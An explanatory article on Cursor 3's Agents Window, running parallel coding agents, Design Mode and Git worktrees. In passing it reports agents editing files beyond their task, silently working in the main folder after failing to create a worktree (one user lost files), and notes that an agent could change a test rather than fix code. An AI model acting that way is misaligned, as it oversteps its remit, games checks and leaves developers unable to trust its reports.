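# How Cursor 3 lets developers run and direct parallel coding agents

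## Coding agents, and how Cursor worked before April 2026

Cursor is a program for writing software with AI. The San Francisco company Anysphere launched it in 2023 as an editor in which a language model suggested the next few lines of code. By early 2026 Anysphere had shifted most of its attention to coding agents, which are language models that use tools such as a file editor and a terminal in a loop until a programming task is done. Cursor 3, released on 2 April 2026, has a new interface for running several agents at once, on different tasks and in different projects.

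### What a coding agent does

A language model takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a program on its own. An agent therefore also needs a harness, which is ordinary software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results.

One example of the cycle involves a real bug that two Cursor employees demonstrated on the Latent Space podcast *Cursor's Third Era*. When a user attached images to a request on the web page where customers start Cursor's agents, then removed some before pressing send, the page sent the removed images anyway.

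Suppose a developer describes this bug to an agent. The harness sends the model the description and a list of available tools. The model replies with a command, perhaps to search the project's files for the word "attachment". The harness runs the search, adds the matches to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. In later replies, the model gives commands to open a likely file, change a line in it, and run the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the rest of the code behaves as it should. If a test fails, the harness adds the error message to the conversation, and the model tries another edit. The loop usually ends when the model replies with a report instead of a command.

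Models read and write text in units called tokens, and providers charge by the token. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that 90% of the tokens Cursor uses are input, and attributes this to the existing code and documentation that agents have to read. The agent loop also adds input, since the conversation goes back to the model at each step, while the output may be a single changed line.

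Tests matter more to an agent than to a person, who can often see that something looks wrong. A developer can also give an agent written rules, such as "do not break the login page", but the model may not follow them. The conference site AI Engineer (2026), summarising advice from Cursor's Zakariasson, notes that a test, unlike a rule, supplies an observable result.

The attachment bug also serves to introduce the vocabulary of Git, the version-control program in which most software teams store their work. The project's files and their recorded history form a repository. Before changing anything, the developer or the agent starts a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main code alone. After the edit comes a commit, which records the new state of the files with a short note on the reason. Git can then show a diff, the lines that the change removes and adds. For this bug an invented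 but typical diff would be:

```diff
- send(prompt, allImages)
+ send(prompt, imagesStillAttached)
```

The branch is still separate from the main code. To bring it in, the developer or agent opens a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can read and comment on while automated checks run the tests again. If the reviewers accept it, someone merges the branch, which adds the fix to the main code.

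An agent can do much of this too. *Caucus V1*, by the software engineer Christopher Meiklejohn (2026), describes Cursor agents that open a pull request, wait for the checks, repair whatever failed and then run the application to produce evidence that the feature works. In the podcast demonstration, the agent first reproduced the attachment bug on its own remote computer and filmed the screen. The request had one image when the agent pressed send and five when it arrived. After the fix, the agent filmed the same steps again, and only one image arrived. One of the Cursor staff said that bugs of this kind used to take a long time to reproduce by hand, and that with the two videos a developer might merge the fix in about 90 seconds. Cursor was demonstrating its own product on a bug it chose, but the example does show how far the agent's loop can extend beyond writing code.

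### From autocompletion to agents

Michael Truell, Sualeh Asif, Arvid Lunnemark and Aman Sanger founded Anysphere in 2022. They had met as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm. Their first idea was software for computer-aided design, but they turned to programming tools in mid-2022. Truell says work on Cursor itself began at the end of that year. In *Q&A*, a customer profile by Anthropic, one of Cursor's model suppliers, he recalls the premise that "eventually all of software was going to flow through models".

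The founders built Cursor from VS Code, Microsoft's integrated development environment (IDE), a program in which developers read, edit and run code. VS Code is open source, so anyone may fork it, which means copying the source code and developing the copy separately. It would have been easier to build an extension, an add-on that runs inside VS Code and can change only what Microsoft allows. GitHub Copilot, an earlier AI assistant, worked that way, and Contrary Research counts its limits as a plug-in among the reasons for starting Cursor. Truell and Asif write in *Meet the new Cursor* that they forked VS Code "so we could shape our own surface". Forking also made Cursor familiar to programmers who already used VS Code, because they found most things where they expected them.

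Cursor's first popular feature was Tab, named after the key that accepts a suggestion. Editors had long been able to finish a word that the programmer had begun to type. *The Era of Tab Continuation* (Pike, 2025) describes how language models let the editor suggest what came next, including text the programmer had not begun. If a programmer wrote the first half of a routine loop, Tab offered the rest. The programmer still decided what to build and in which file, and accepted or rejected each suggestion within a second or two.

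Agents took over larger pieces of work. The developer wrote a request in a panel beside the code, watched as the agent searched, edited and ran commands, and stepped in when it went wrong. These early agents ran locally, on the developer's own computer. According to the session description Anthropic (2026) published for a talk by Alexi Robbins, Cursor's head of engineering for this area, local agents compete for the machine's resources, cannot verify their own work, and limit a developer to one or two tasks at a time.

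Anysphere had offered cloud agents as an alternative since June 2025, according to its staff on the podcast. A cloud agent runs on a remote machine and keeps working when the developer's computer is off. At first, that machine usually lacked the set-up needed to run the customer's project, so an agent could write code but often could not test it. One Anysphere engineer told Latent Space that the company's own engineers used cloud agents for small wording changes at that stage. The agents could test their work properly only after Anysphere gave them a prepared machine with a full desktop in early 2026.

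### Cursor 2.0

On 29 October 2025 Anysphere released Cursor 2.0, the first version whose layout put agents ahead of files. It listed agents where an ordinary editor lists files. Developers could still open files in the new layout or go back to the old one. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that up to eight agents could work on a single request, each in an isolated copy of the code, either in a Git worktree (a second working copy on the same computer) or on a remote machine.

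A developer might give eight agents the same job because their results differ and the developer can pick the best. Cursor said in its announcement that having several models attempt one problem "significantly improves the final output", especially on harder tasks, but it gave no measurements. The company's staff later said on the podcast that four models might return four diffs of 700 lines each, and nobody wanted to read them all. In the announcement, Cursor had named reviewing code and testing changes as the new bottlenecks. It offered a quicker way to view an agent's changes and a built-in browser in which an agent could test its work. Because of that browser, the complaint that local agents cannot verify their own work was already too sweeping when Robbins repeated it in his 2026 talk.

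The same release included Composer, Anysphere's first in-house coding model. Until then, Cursor had depended on models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which also sold competing coding agents. Bloomberg's *AI Coding Leader Cursor Says New Agent Fields Tougher Tasks* (2025) reports that the company expected Composer to handle tasks largely on its own, such as building an app from scratch to sell custom-designed cookies or solving a difficult bug.

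Anysphere promoted Composer for its speed, saying it was four times as fast as models of similar intelligence and finished most turns in under 30 seconds. The Decoder noted that it was slightly less accurate than the best coding models on the company's own benchmark. That can be a sensible trade for a developer who watches the agent work, because a wrong answer after 20 seconds is easier to put up with than one after five minutes. In *Composer*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reported that he tried the model on launch day and found no way to use it outside Cursor.

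### The "third era" essay

In January 2026 Lee Robinson, who leads developer education at Cursor, said at an event the company sponsored that "The IDE is kind of dead" (Every, *What the Team Behind Cursor Knows About the Future of Code*, 2026). The same month Cursor publicised an experiment in which hundreds of agents worked for a week on a web browser (Fortune, 2026). In late February Truell, now chief executive, explained the thinking behind this in an essay, "The third era of AI software development".

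The essay divides the recent history of programming into three stages. In the first, Tab completed the programmer's lines and was good at repetitive code. In the second, synchronous agents carry out longer tasks while the developer follows along and responds. Truell dates their rise to the summer of 2025 and says it sped up sharply with the models of the following winter. In the third, a developer hands a task to a cloud agent, leaves, and comes back perhaps hours later to logs, video recordings and a working preview. Cursor's Spanish listing of the essay, *La tercera era del desarrollo de software con IA*, describes the change as autonomous cloud agents taking on larger tasks over longer periods.

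Truell writes that in this third stage, agents produce nearly all of the code. Several agents run at once, while developers divide up the work, review the results and give feedback. He compares this to developers building a factory that makes their software.

Three figures support the argument, and all three are Anysphere's figures about itself. gu-log's *Cursor's CEO Says It Out Loud* (2026), a blog that goes through the essay passage by passage, quotes them:

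| What Anysphere reported | March 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tab users for each agent user | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Use of agents, relative to a year earlier | – | more than 15 times |
| Share of the company's own merged pull requests that cloud agents created | – | 35% |

The reversal in the first row is large, but it counts people who use agents of any kind, including agents they watch as they work. Latent Space introduced its podcast by saying that cloud agents had overtaken the editor, but the ratio doesn't show this. It also doesn't show that people gave up Tab. If the fifteenfold growth also refers to users (the essay refers only to usage), the number of Tab users must have tripled over the same year to produce the two-to-one ratio. Many people presumably use both Tab and agents.

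Only the 35% bears directly on the third stage. LongPort's *"AI Programming Star" Cursor CEO*, a financial news report on the essay, and InfoQ's *Cursor 3 Introduces Agent-First Interface, Moving beyond the IDE Model* (2026) both repeat it as the company's number, while Anthropic's description of the Robbins talk gives a vaguer "30%+". The figure counts pull requests, so a corrected typo has the same weight as a new payment system, and gu-log is wrong to read it as the share of Anysphere's code that cloud agents wrote. It also leaves out attempts that nobody merged. Anysphere's engineers build the agents, know their quirks and have every reason to use them, so other companies should not expect to reach 35% just by installing the product.

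Truell admits one obstacle, flaky tests, which sometimes fail although nothing is wrong with the code. A programmer who knows a test is flaky just runs it again. With many agents at work, Truell writes, such a test "turns into a failure that interrupts every agent run". He still predicted that cloud agents would do the vast majority of development work within a year, by February 2027.

*The Factory Model* (Osmani, 2026) took up the factory image within days, but added that while coding had changed dramatically, software engineering, at its core, had not. Someone still has to work out what the program should do and whether it does it. Truell seems to agree at least in part. In *Cursor CEO warns vibe coding builds 'shaky foundations'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a Fortune article from a month after the essay, he objects to "vibe coding", which means having AI build software without looking at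 the code. His objection is a little at odds with Cursor showing developers a video before the diff, though Cursor's staff insist that the video is only a place to start a review.

### Glass and Composer 2

If agents need less help from people, that is a problem for a company that sells an editor. *The future of Cursor is becoming claude code?* (2026), a post on Cursor's user forum, quotes a March 2026 article about a staff meeting where the leadership warned of turbulent months and made "Build the best coding model" everyone's new top priority. They were worried about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which developers run from a terminal without an editor.

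Composer 2 followed in March 2026. Truell and Asif call it a frontier coding model, meaning it competes with the best available, and recommend it for quick rounds of changes. It had higher usage limits than the models Cursor bought from other companies, which made it attractive to anyone who wanted to run several agents at once.

Meanwhile, a group of early users was testing a new interface. Its code name was Glass, according to the blog of Beeble, an email and storage company. The blog is a weak source, and Truell and Asif mention "alpha users" but not the name Glass. Anysphere wrote this interface from scratch, whereas Cursor 2.0 had rearranged the editor the company forked from VS Code. The testers liked keeping the best parts of the IDE next to the newer agent features. Anysphere released the new interface to everyone as Cursor 3 and kept the old editor available.

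## The Agents Window released on 2 April 2026

By the spring of 2026, agents wrote most of Anysphere's code, but in their launch post Truell and Asif describe engineers "still micromanaging individual agents", trying to follow several conversations, and jumping between terminals, tools and windows. Cursor 2.0 had a list of agents but, as InfoQ points out, no built-in way to run them in different repositories, so someone working on three projects might have three copies of the editor open.

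Cursor 3 brings this work together in the Agents Window. Developers open it by pressing Cmd+Shift+P (Ctrl+Shift+P on Windows) and choosing "Open Agents Window", according to Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that stores copies of Cursor's documentation. A similar command leads back to the editor, and the window and editor can stay open at the same time.

The window lists repositories on the left, shows a conversation with one agent in the middle, and opens files, changes and web pages on the right. The developer describes a feature in ordinary language and picks the model that should build it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cursor refreshes its vibe coding platform with focus on AI agents* (2026). The project's file tree, which most editors put on the left, is in a separate tab. This annoyed one tester at the technology publication Every, who had spent years looking to the left to find things.

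### The sidebar

The sidebar lists every agent, local or cloud. The developer GDS K S reports in *Cursor 3 ships parallel AI agents* (2026), after three weeks of use, that it shows each agent's task, repository and where it is running. Clicking an agent opens its conversation and changes, and the user can then give it new instructions. A button moves a session between the laptop and the cloud.

The list also includes agents that developers launch from a phone, a web page, the chat program Slack, the code-hosting site GitHub, or Linear, where teams track their tasks. An early tester, simplyluke, gave an example in the Hacker News discussion *Cursor 3*, which adamfeldman (2026) opened on launch day. The tester's team hands simpler tasks to cloud agents from Linear, and the tester picks up a task in Cursor when it turns out to need some back and forth.

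Anysphere's promotional launch picture shows dozens of agents in the sidebar, though few developers will have had a list that long. The Decoder's *New Cursor 3 ditches the classic IDE layout for an "agent-first" interface* describes the selected agent, a cloud agent that had spent ten hours looking for the cause of flaky tests and returned videos, a summary and test results.

Only one Agents Window can be open at a time, whereas a developer can have dozens of editor windows. People with several screens disliked this. In the *Cursor 3* thread on Cursor's forum, one user had mainly expected to watch several agents side by side and found that the new window could not do it. According to Cursor's changelog, the old editor did get this feature in version 3.0, through Agent Tabs that show several conversations next to each other or in a grid.

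At launch, different agents could work in different repositories, but each agent was limited to one. Anysphere soon added multi-root workspaces, which let one agent work in several repositories, though not at first for cloud agents. Users in *Multi-root support in Agents Window* asked for cloud support straight away, since a cloud agent that can access only part of a product's code is of limited use to a team that splits the code across repositories.

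### Reviewing and committing

When an agent finishes, the developer opens the diff view to read and edit its changes. From there they can stage the changes (choose which ones go into the next commit), commit them, and open or manage the pull request. Many people used to have to use a separate Git program or go to GitHub for these steps.

The old editor lets the developer step through an agent's edits and keep or discard each one. The Agents Window did not have this feature at launch, and a user in the *Cursor 3* thread called the window "mostly unusable" as a result. Another forum thread, *When using 'Agents Window', should Approve/Undo diffs be visible and actionable*, recommended going back to the editor for that kind of review. Both windows have checkpoints, which restore the code to an earlier state.

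Other users complained that the diff view showed everything since the last commit, when they wanted to see only the changes from the agent's latest turn. The full diff suits a developer who comes back after an hour and reviews the work like a colleague's pull request, but it is a step backwards for one who corrects the agent every few minutes, because it mixes new edits with ones they have already read.

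### The browser and Design Mode

The Agents Window keeps the built-in browser from Cursor 2.0. In version 3.0, Anysphere restricted the subagent that operates the browser to browser tools, to keep it on task. If the subagent cannot reach an element through the page's code, it can take a screenshot and click at a position on it, a fallback also added in 3.0.

The browser in the new window had problems at first. In *Cursor 3.0 Agentic IDE*, oliverkidd (2026) reported that pages did not refresh after code changes and that the browser did not save logins. Some payment forms accepted typing only when the browser's developer console was open.

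Design Mode, also new in version 3.0, runs inside this browser. The user switches it on, points at an element on the page and types what should change. Pointing avoids a common ambiguity in written descriptions, where "the grey button under the total" may fit three buttons.

The agent then receives a screenshot and a description of the element. The current documentation, Cursor's *Design Mode*, gives the contents: the element's type and identifiers, its place in the page's structure, up to 200 characters of its text, its size and position, and six style properties such as colour and font size. For sites that use the React, Vue or Svelte frameworks, the agent also gets the name of the component, the piece of source code that produces the element. A simplified, invented message about a button on a shop's order page might contain:

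```text
element:    button, class "cancel-order"
text:       Cancel order
size:       96 × 32 pixels
component:  OrderActions > CancelButton
request:    Move this away from "Reorder"
```

The component name probably saves the agent the most work. A finished page in the browser can look very little like its source code, but an agent can search the repository for "CancelButton" and go straight to the right file.

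Anysphere extended Design Mode in June. Nilsson, Huang and Lu explain in *Direct agents with visual prompts in Design Mode* that a user can select two elements and ask for one to match the other, draw on a frozen image of the page, or speak the request aloud. The user can also send a second request before the agent has finished the first. They recommend a fast model for this because small visual edits tend to come in a series, each prompted by how the last one looks.

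### The Await tool

Agents also have to wait for commands. A large set of tests may take ten minutes, and a command that starts a web server keeps running until someone stops it. An agent that waits for the server command to finish will wait forever. If it doesn't wait at all, it may open the page before the server is ready, get an error, and start fixing code that wasn't broken.

Version 3.0 gave agents a tool called Await, which lets them pause until a background command finishes or its output contains a certain word, such as "Ready" or "Error". An agent can also use Await to wait for the result when it has given part of a task to a subagent.

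### One feature, three agents

An invented example shows how these parts work together. An online shop wants to let customers cancel an order within 30 minutes of placing it. The shop has one repository for the backend, the server program that stores orders, and another for the frontend, the pages customers see.

The developer's first decision comes before any agent starts. The page and the server have to agree on a way to communicate, and an agent in the frontend repository cannot see code that another agent is still writing in the backend. The developer decides that the page will send its request to the address `/orders/{id}/cancel` and that the server will reply either "cancelled" or "too late". This goes into the instructions for all three agents:

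| Agent | Where it works | Task | Off limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backend | Backend repository | Accept cancellations for 30 minutes | Test files |
| Frontend | Frontend repository | Add a "Cancel order" button and a "too late" message | Payment pages |
| Tests | Backend repository, in a worktree | Test cancellation against the agreed description | Everything except test files |

The last column follows the advice of GDS K S, who gave three agents a real clean-up job on logging, error handling and missing tests. GDS K S found that agents without explicit limits drift into files they share with others. The worktree keeps the test agent and the backend agent from overwriting each other's work, but it does not prevent conflicts when their branches are merged. GDS K S's own split carried some of that risk because the logging and error-handling agents both edited the same folder, and programs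 often log errors in the same lines that handle them.

All three agents now appear in the sidebar. The developer does other work and checks on them about every ten minutes, as GDS K S did. At one check, the backend agent has stopped to ask whether the shop should refund a cancelled order automatically or have an employee approve the refund. The answer isn't in the code, so the developer asks the person responsible for payments, then tells the agent that refunds should be automatic.

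Meanwhile, the frontend agent has started the site, waited for the word "Ready", and opened the order page. The backend isn't finished, so the page uses made-up replies. The button works, but it is right beside "Reorder", so customers could easily press the wrong one. The developer points at the button in Design Mode and asks for more space between the two.

Once the backend agent is done, the developer tells the test agent to bring the backend branch into its own and run the tests. One fails. The test cancels an order that is exactly 30 minutes old and expects this to work, but the server refuses. Both agents followed their instructions, which did not cover the case. The developer has to choose, and decides in the customer's favour:

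```diff
- if (orderAge < THIRTY_MINUTES) {
+ if (orderAge <= THIRTY_MINUTES) {
```

An agent told only to make the tests pass could just as easily have changed the test, leaving the shop with a rule that nobody had chosen.

The developer notices in the diff view that the frontend agent has also tidied up a file unrelated to cancelling orders. Unrequested improvements like this were the most common failure GDS K S saw. The developer stages and commits everything except that file, then opens the pull requests. Colleagues review them and the automated checks run.

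The developer also decides the order of merging. The backend goes in first because a new server address does no harm while no page uses it, whereas a button without a working server behind it would fail for customers. The tests follow, then the frontend. GDS K S advises running the tests after every merge, so that the developer can tell which branch caused a failure.

The Agents Window does not automatically merge the agents' work, enforce an order, or stop two agents from editing the same file, GDS K S notes. In the same post, GDS K S estimates that three afternoons of work were done in one, but this is one developer's estimate for jobs that were easy to separate.

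### What "built from scratch" means

Truell and Asif write that they built the new interface "from scratch, centered around agents". Some readers took this to mean that Cursor had abandoned VS Code. Every called the window a departure from the VS Code fork, and the blog post *Cursor 3 Is Not an IDE Update* described it as a new application that was "Cursor's own code, top to bottom" and that Microsoft could no longer affect.

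Version details that users copied from the program into bug reports contradict this. On 4 April, Halo1 (2026) posted the details of version 3.0.9 from the new window, which included VS Code 1.105.1 and Electron 39.8.1. (Electron is a framework that combines a web page with a browser to make a desktop program, and VS Code also runs on it.) oliverkidd's report on version 3.0.12 lists the same VS Code version.

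The editor and the Agents Window belong to a single program, still based on VS Code, and Anysphere wrote only the interface from scratch. The clearest evidence is two user reports on version 3.0.16, one from the editor, in the *Cursor 3* thread, and one from the Agents Window, in *Latest cursor update make eidtor window stop working* (2026). Both list the same build identifier and the same VS Code and Electron versions, but the layout line reads "editor" in one and "glass" in the other. The version numbers don't show how much of VS Code's code the new window uses.

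The Agents Window is a new interface on an old base and did not automatically get the old interface's features, which helps to explain what was missing. At launch, it did not support VS Code extensions, custom themes or Ctrl+K, the shortcut for asking a model to rewrite a few selected lines. Truell and Asif had promised full support for jumping from a function's name to its definition, but Cursor's staff admitted on the forum that this was still unstable.

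Anysphere has kept updating Cursor's VS Code base. A user's report from July, in *I am forced to use Cursor Agents instead of Cursor IDE*, lists version 1.125.0 of VS Code's extension interface and a newer version of Electron. Cursor therefore still depends on Microsoft's code, although the new window may have made some of Microsoft's restrictions on extensions less important.

### Lost users and satisfied ones

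The first complaints were about finding the window. Henry (2026) complained on the forum on 2 April that Cursor had shipped a major version without telling anyone what was new, and an employee replied with links about six hours later. In companies on the Enterprise plan, administrators controlled access for the first two weeks. The setting they had to change was called Glass, but Cursor's announcement used only the name Agents Window. One user asked whether it needed the latest macOS, presumably because Apple also uses "glass" for its current design. Another got access by signing out, pressing a button that appeared at the top, and signing in again.

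Some people had the opposite problem and could not get back to the editor from the new window. Halo1 was still stuck there after installing an older version. An employee suggested opening a new window from the File menu or typing `cursor --classic` in a terminal. In version 3.0.16 the button for the editor did nothing for at least one user, and staff called this a known issue. Some of the anger at launch came from people who believed they had lost the editor for good. A forum user who had begged Cursor not to replace it apologised after discovering that it was still there.

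Others liked the window from the start. simplyluke called it "a really solid release", better suited to work in which agents do most of the coding, with the editor close by for changes. A user in the *Cursor 3* thread said it had solved many of their problems with working on several projects, though they missed the editor's automatic code review. Every's staff, who tested it for about a week before release, found it fast and light but too unfinished to switch to, partly because it had no way to create a branch.

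In forum posts, people who mostly review results and work on several projects at once tended to like the window, while those who read and edit code all day missed their extensions. We can't tell from these posts what share of users was happy.

### Who should drive

The most serious objection would have applied even to a finished product. A Hacker News user, seamossfet, wanted Cursor to keep its old philosophy of "letting the developer drive and the agent assist". Even with agents writing code, this user spent most of the time reading and reasoning about it, and found that snippets in a chat window made it harder to keep the whole program in mind. Another commenter, quoted by InfoQ, doubted that one product could support both agents, which need to work in the background, and people editing code, who need precise control.

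A Cursor engineer replied within minutes that the editor still existed and that people could use both windows or ignore the new one. The engineer said the company still believed in the old philosophy, which was why the Agents Window let developers open files, edit them and jump to definitions.

That reply fairly describes what the window lets developers do, but seamossfet had complained about what it shows them. The reply also slightly overstated how well the product worked. In those first weeks, jumping to definitions often failed, and developers who wanted to check code closely were better off in the editor.

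The release also changed the editor. The changelog for version 3.0 includes the line "Removed cloud agents from the Editor", although staff told the forum that the new features were "additive". Developers who had managed cloud agents from a panel beside their code now had to manage them in the new window, and one wrote that the change had destroyed their workflow.

People at Anysphere also differed on how long the editor would matter. Forum staff said it "isn't going anywhere" and remained a primary focus. According to Claw Times, Jonas Nelle, one of the company's heads of engineering, told WIRED that much of the product that had got Cursor this far was "not as important going forward anymore". Truell and Asif promised to keep investing in the editor "until codebases are self-driving".

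Cursor has kept the editor so far. When it added spoken conversations with agents on 6 November, they worked in both windows, according to Releasebot's *Cursor Updates & Release Notes* (2026). But one user in the *Cursor 3* thread, who found the Agents Window good for coordinating work, was tired of features that existed in only one of the two windows: "I don't want to learn two different applications."

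A few of the unhappy users said they would go back to plain VS Code. But in May, VS Code added a preview of its own Agents window, which GitHub (2026) describes as focused on completing tasks rather than editing code.

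## Keeping agents' changes apart, April to September 2026

Two agents working in the same repository at once can spoil each other's work. On a developer's own computer, Cursor's main protection against this is the Git worktree, a second working copy with its own files and branch. Anysphere rebuilt the feature twice in April 2026, first replacing most of the code with written instructions to the model and then, after complaints, bringing code back.

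### Two agents, one file

Suppose an online shop has a file that works out what a customer pays:

```js
function total(order) {
  return order.subtotal;
}
```

One agent has to add a £5 delivery charge and another a 10% discount. If both work in the same folder, this can happen:

| Time | Delivery agent | Discount agent | Amount the file returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Reads the file | Reads the file | `order.subtotal` |
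| 10:01 | Saves its change | Still working | `order.subtotal + 5` |
| 10:02 | Starts the tests | Saves its own version | `order.subtotal * 0.9` |
| 10:03 | Gets a failed test | Reports success | `order.subtotal * 0.9` |

The delivery charge is gone, so the delivery agent now has a failure that its own code did not cause. It may well restore its line and overwrite the discount. *Cursor with Git Worktree*, a guide on a small website, warns of this race between agents in two Cursor windows.

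Many editing tools replace a short passage instead of the whole file, and the edit fails if that passage has changed since the agent read it. This prevents some lost changes, but the tests still run on a mixture of two unfinished features. The agents also share a branch, so if one commits everything in the folder, it also commits the other's unfinished work.

Two Git commands avoid this:

```bash
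git worktree add ../shop-delivery -b delivery
git worktree add ../shop-discount -b discount
```

Each command creates a folder with its own copy of the project's files, on a new branch. The delivery agent works and runs its tests in the first folder, and the discount agent does the same in the second. The folders share one history, as Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees* explains for the same feature in Claude Code. A commit from one folder is therefore immediately available in the other.

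Worktrees are older than coding agents. GitHub's *What are git worktrees, and why should I use them?* describes how developers traditionally used them to fix urgent bugs in a temporary folder without disturbing work in progress. It says that for a long time, most developers had never heard of them.

### What worktrees do not prevent

In this example, both agents changed the same line. Git merges the first branch without trouble, then stops at the second and shows both versions:

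```text
<<<<<<< HEAD
  return order.subtotal + 5;
=======
  return order.subtotal * 0.9;
>>>>>>> discount
```

This is a merge conflict, and someone has to decide how to combine the lines. On a £20 order, the customer pays £23 if the discount applies only to the goods and £22.50 if it also applies to delivery. Neither agent had to consider that choice. The worktrees only postponed the conflict until both changes were finished and someone could compare them.

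Changes can also contradict each other without causing a merge conflict. Say one agent makes `total` return pence instead of pounds, while another builds a receipt page that prints the result after a pound sign. The agents edited different files, so Git merges both changes, and a £23 order appears on the receipt as £2300. Only a test or a person looking at the page after the merge would catch this.

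Worktrees separate files, but programs running on one computer still share other things, such as network ports. Websites under development usually run on a numbered port, often 3000, and two servers can't normally use the same one. Ingvar complained in *How to work with worktrees?* that Cursor's agents always tried to use port 3000. In the worst case, an agent opens the page on that port and tests another agent's site.

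Parallel agents can also interfere with each other through a shared database. If one agent renames a column, another's code may stop working even though its files haven't changed. The developer Damian Galarza describes this problem with parallel Claude Code agents in Rails applications. He fixes it with a script that gives each worktree its own database, named after the branch.

Under Kortix's *worktree*, the software project's instructions for its agents, each worktree gets its own ports but shares one local database with the others, which makes set-up faster. The developer can ask for a separate database, for instance when a task changes the database's structure or deletes data.

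### From a new folder to a pull request

A new worktree contains only the files that Git tracks. Most projects also need files that developers keep out of Git, especially installed dependencies (the libraries the program uses) and an environment file, usually `.env`, that holds passwords and local settings. Without these files, an agent often cannot start the program or run its tests.

Developers can list the missing steps in a file called `.cursor/worktrees.json`. Cursor's *Worktrees*, a page of documentation, gives this example for a JavaScript project:

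```json
{
  "setup-worktree": [
    "npm ci",
    "cp $ROOT_WORKTREE_PATH/.env .env"
  ]
}
```

The first command installs the dependencies, and the second copies the environment file from the main working copy. A team with both Windows and Mac computers can give separate commands for each. Cursor advises against linking to the main copy's dependencies to save time and disk space, because this can cause problems in the main copy.

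The copied `.env` often contains the address of the developer's database, in which case every worktree connects to the same one. Another example in the documentation copies the file and then updates the database's structure. If the database is shared, creating a worktree for one agent could break the program for all the others.

In the Agents Window, the developer chooses a worktree when starting an agent or moves a running agent into one. Cursor creates the folder and runs the set-up commands, and the agent works there. The developer reviews the changes, asks for corrections if necessary, then commits the result and opens a pull request from the worktree. These steps follow the September documentation. SpaceX, which acquired Cursor in August, renamed the product Grok Build at the end of November, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

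In the editor, the developer types commands in the chat instead:

```text
/worktree fix the failing auth tests and update the login copy
```

Here too, the agent can open a pull request from the worktree. To try the change first in the main folder, where the program already runs, the developer can bring it over with `/apply-worktree` and then remove the worktree with `/delete-worktree`. The Agents Window has a button for moving a branch into the main folder.

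### The April reversal

In Cursor 2, developers picked "Local", "Worktree" or "Cloud" from a menu when they started an agent. Cursor created the worktree in its own folder, `~/.cursor/worktrees/`, and merged the agent's changes into the developer's current branch when the developer applied them, as staff explain in *How do you get worktree edits to "apply"?*.

In March 2026 the option disappeared from Cursor's nightly test versions. Staff in the forum thread *Can't find a way to run an agent on a worktree* first said that worktrees were temporarily unavailable, then that users should type `/worktree`. Cursor 3.0 extended this change to all users on 2 April, along with `/best-of-n`, which gives several models the same task in separate worktrees.

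The new command consisted mostly of written instructions. When a developer typed it, Cursor added them to the conversation, telling the model to create a worktree, run the set-up commands and stay in the new folder. In the conference talk *Replacing 12K LoC with a 200 LoC Skill*, Gomes (2026), the Cursor engineer who made the change, says that about 200 lines of instructions replaced around 15,000 lines of code, although the talk's title gives the original total as 12,000.

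Gomes said Cursor made the change because only a small group of advanced users worked with worktrees and the old code took a lot of maintenance. The instructions also let users move to a worktree halfway through a conversation. Because the text was on Cursor's servers, Gomes could improve it without anyone having to install an update.

Many of the people who relied on worktrees were angry. In the thread where Cursor announced the commands, one user had tried more than 20 times without getting any session to work in a worktree, and went back to Cursor 2 "so I can actually get some work done". Sometimes the agent failed to create the folder and kept working in the main one, which this user considered worse than stopping.

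Other users got a worktree, but the agent skipped the set-up. One found that the agent had ignored the configuration file, so the environment files were missing and parts of the task failed. This user also had to say in every message that the changes belonged in the worktree, or some would end up in the main folder.

The command also failed in Plan Mode, in which an agent plans before it edits anything, and staff confirmed the problem. The sandbox, which restricts what an agent's commands can do without permission, repeatedly stopped the set-up to ask for approval, so developers who wanted to leave an agent alone had to keep coming back.

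Applying a change used to take one click, but now took a conversation, which used tokens. The set-up messages also stayed in the chat, so they probably added to the cost of every later step. Users called the new method much slower. Gomes said it only felt slower, because the set-up was now visible. Neither side gave timings, but the users were also counting the time spent applying and undoing changes.

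The Agents Window was worse. It had a "Worktree" option but not the new commands. In *Starting an agent with a worktree does not create a worktree*, staff admitted that if the agent did not follow its internal instruction, it would "quietly keep working in the main working directory". The user who reported this had already deleted some files from what looked like a worktree but was the main folder, and Git had no copy of them.

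Gomes announced in the same talk that Anysphere would bring proper worktrees to the new window, because people who run many agents were more likely to use that window. Staff in *No "/apply-worktree" in new Agent Window* promised something closer to Cursor 2 and suggested merging the agent's branch by hand in a terminal until then.

Cursor fixed this problem in version 3.2, released on 24 April according to *Cursor 3.2 Reframes the IDE as an Agent Execution Runtime* (Ashley, 2026). The program itself now created worktrees in the Agents Window, and developers could bring a branch into the main folder for testing with one click. The release also added `/multitask`, which splits work among subagents.

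The editor kept the commands. Under Cursor's announcement, *Worktrees in Agents Window*, a user asked when the old controls would return to the editor, since users of the commands could only "HOPE they work". In the new window, each worktree belonged to the agent that created it, so a developer could not start a second agent in the same worktree, for example to review the first one's work. Staff in *How to create a new agent on an existing worktree* said they were tracking this for improvement.

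### Why code does this better than instructions

Most models can create a worktree, which takes one command. Staying in it is harder, because the model has to choose the right folder each time it edits a file or runs a test. Gomes found that agents were more likely to work outside their worktree in long sessions. As a hypothetical example, if a model chooses correctly 99.9% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 61% chance of completing 500 steps without a mistake.

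A program can choose an agent's folder once, create it, run the set-up and start every command there, even if the model loses track of the folder. It can also refuse edits anywhere else, as Cursor 2 did, according to Gomes. If the folder can't be created, the program can stop with an error, whereas a model may continue without it in an attempt to be helpful.

Gomes tried to improve the instructions. One automated test checked whether the agent had worked in its worktree, and another checked whether it had changed the main folder, since an agent can complete its task correctly and still leave stray edits behind. Haiku, a small Anthropic model, often edited files outside its worktree, while Composer and Grok did much better. Gomes gave no scores, and the tests did not yet include very long sessions. Anysphere planned to train later Composer models on worktree tasks, which had not been part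 of Composer 2's training.

Program code has bugs too. In February, kmx reported in *Worktree lost when model switches* that an agent in Cursor 2.5 had left its worktree when the account ran out of money and Cursor switched to a cheaper model. Gomes's claim that leaving had been "physically impossible" was therefore too strong, though staff could not reproduce this case. According to *Cursor's WorktreeManager force-deleted my git branch when cleaning up agent worktrees*, in December 2025 the cleanup code deleted a branch the user had created before starting the agent.

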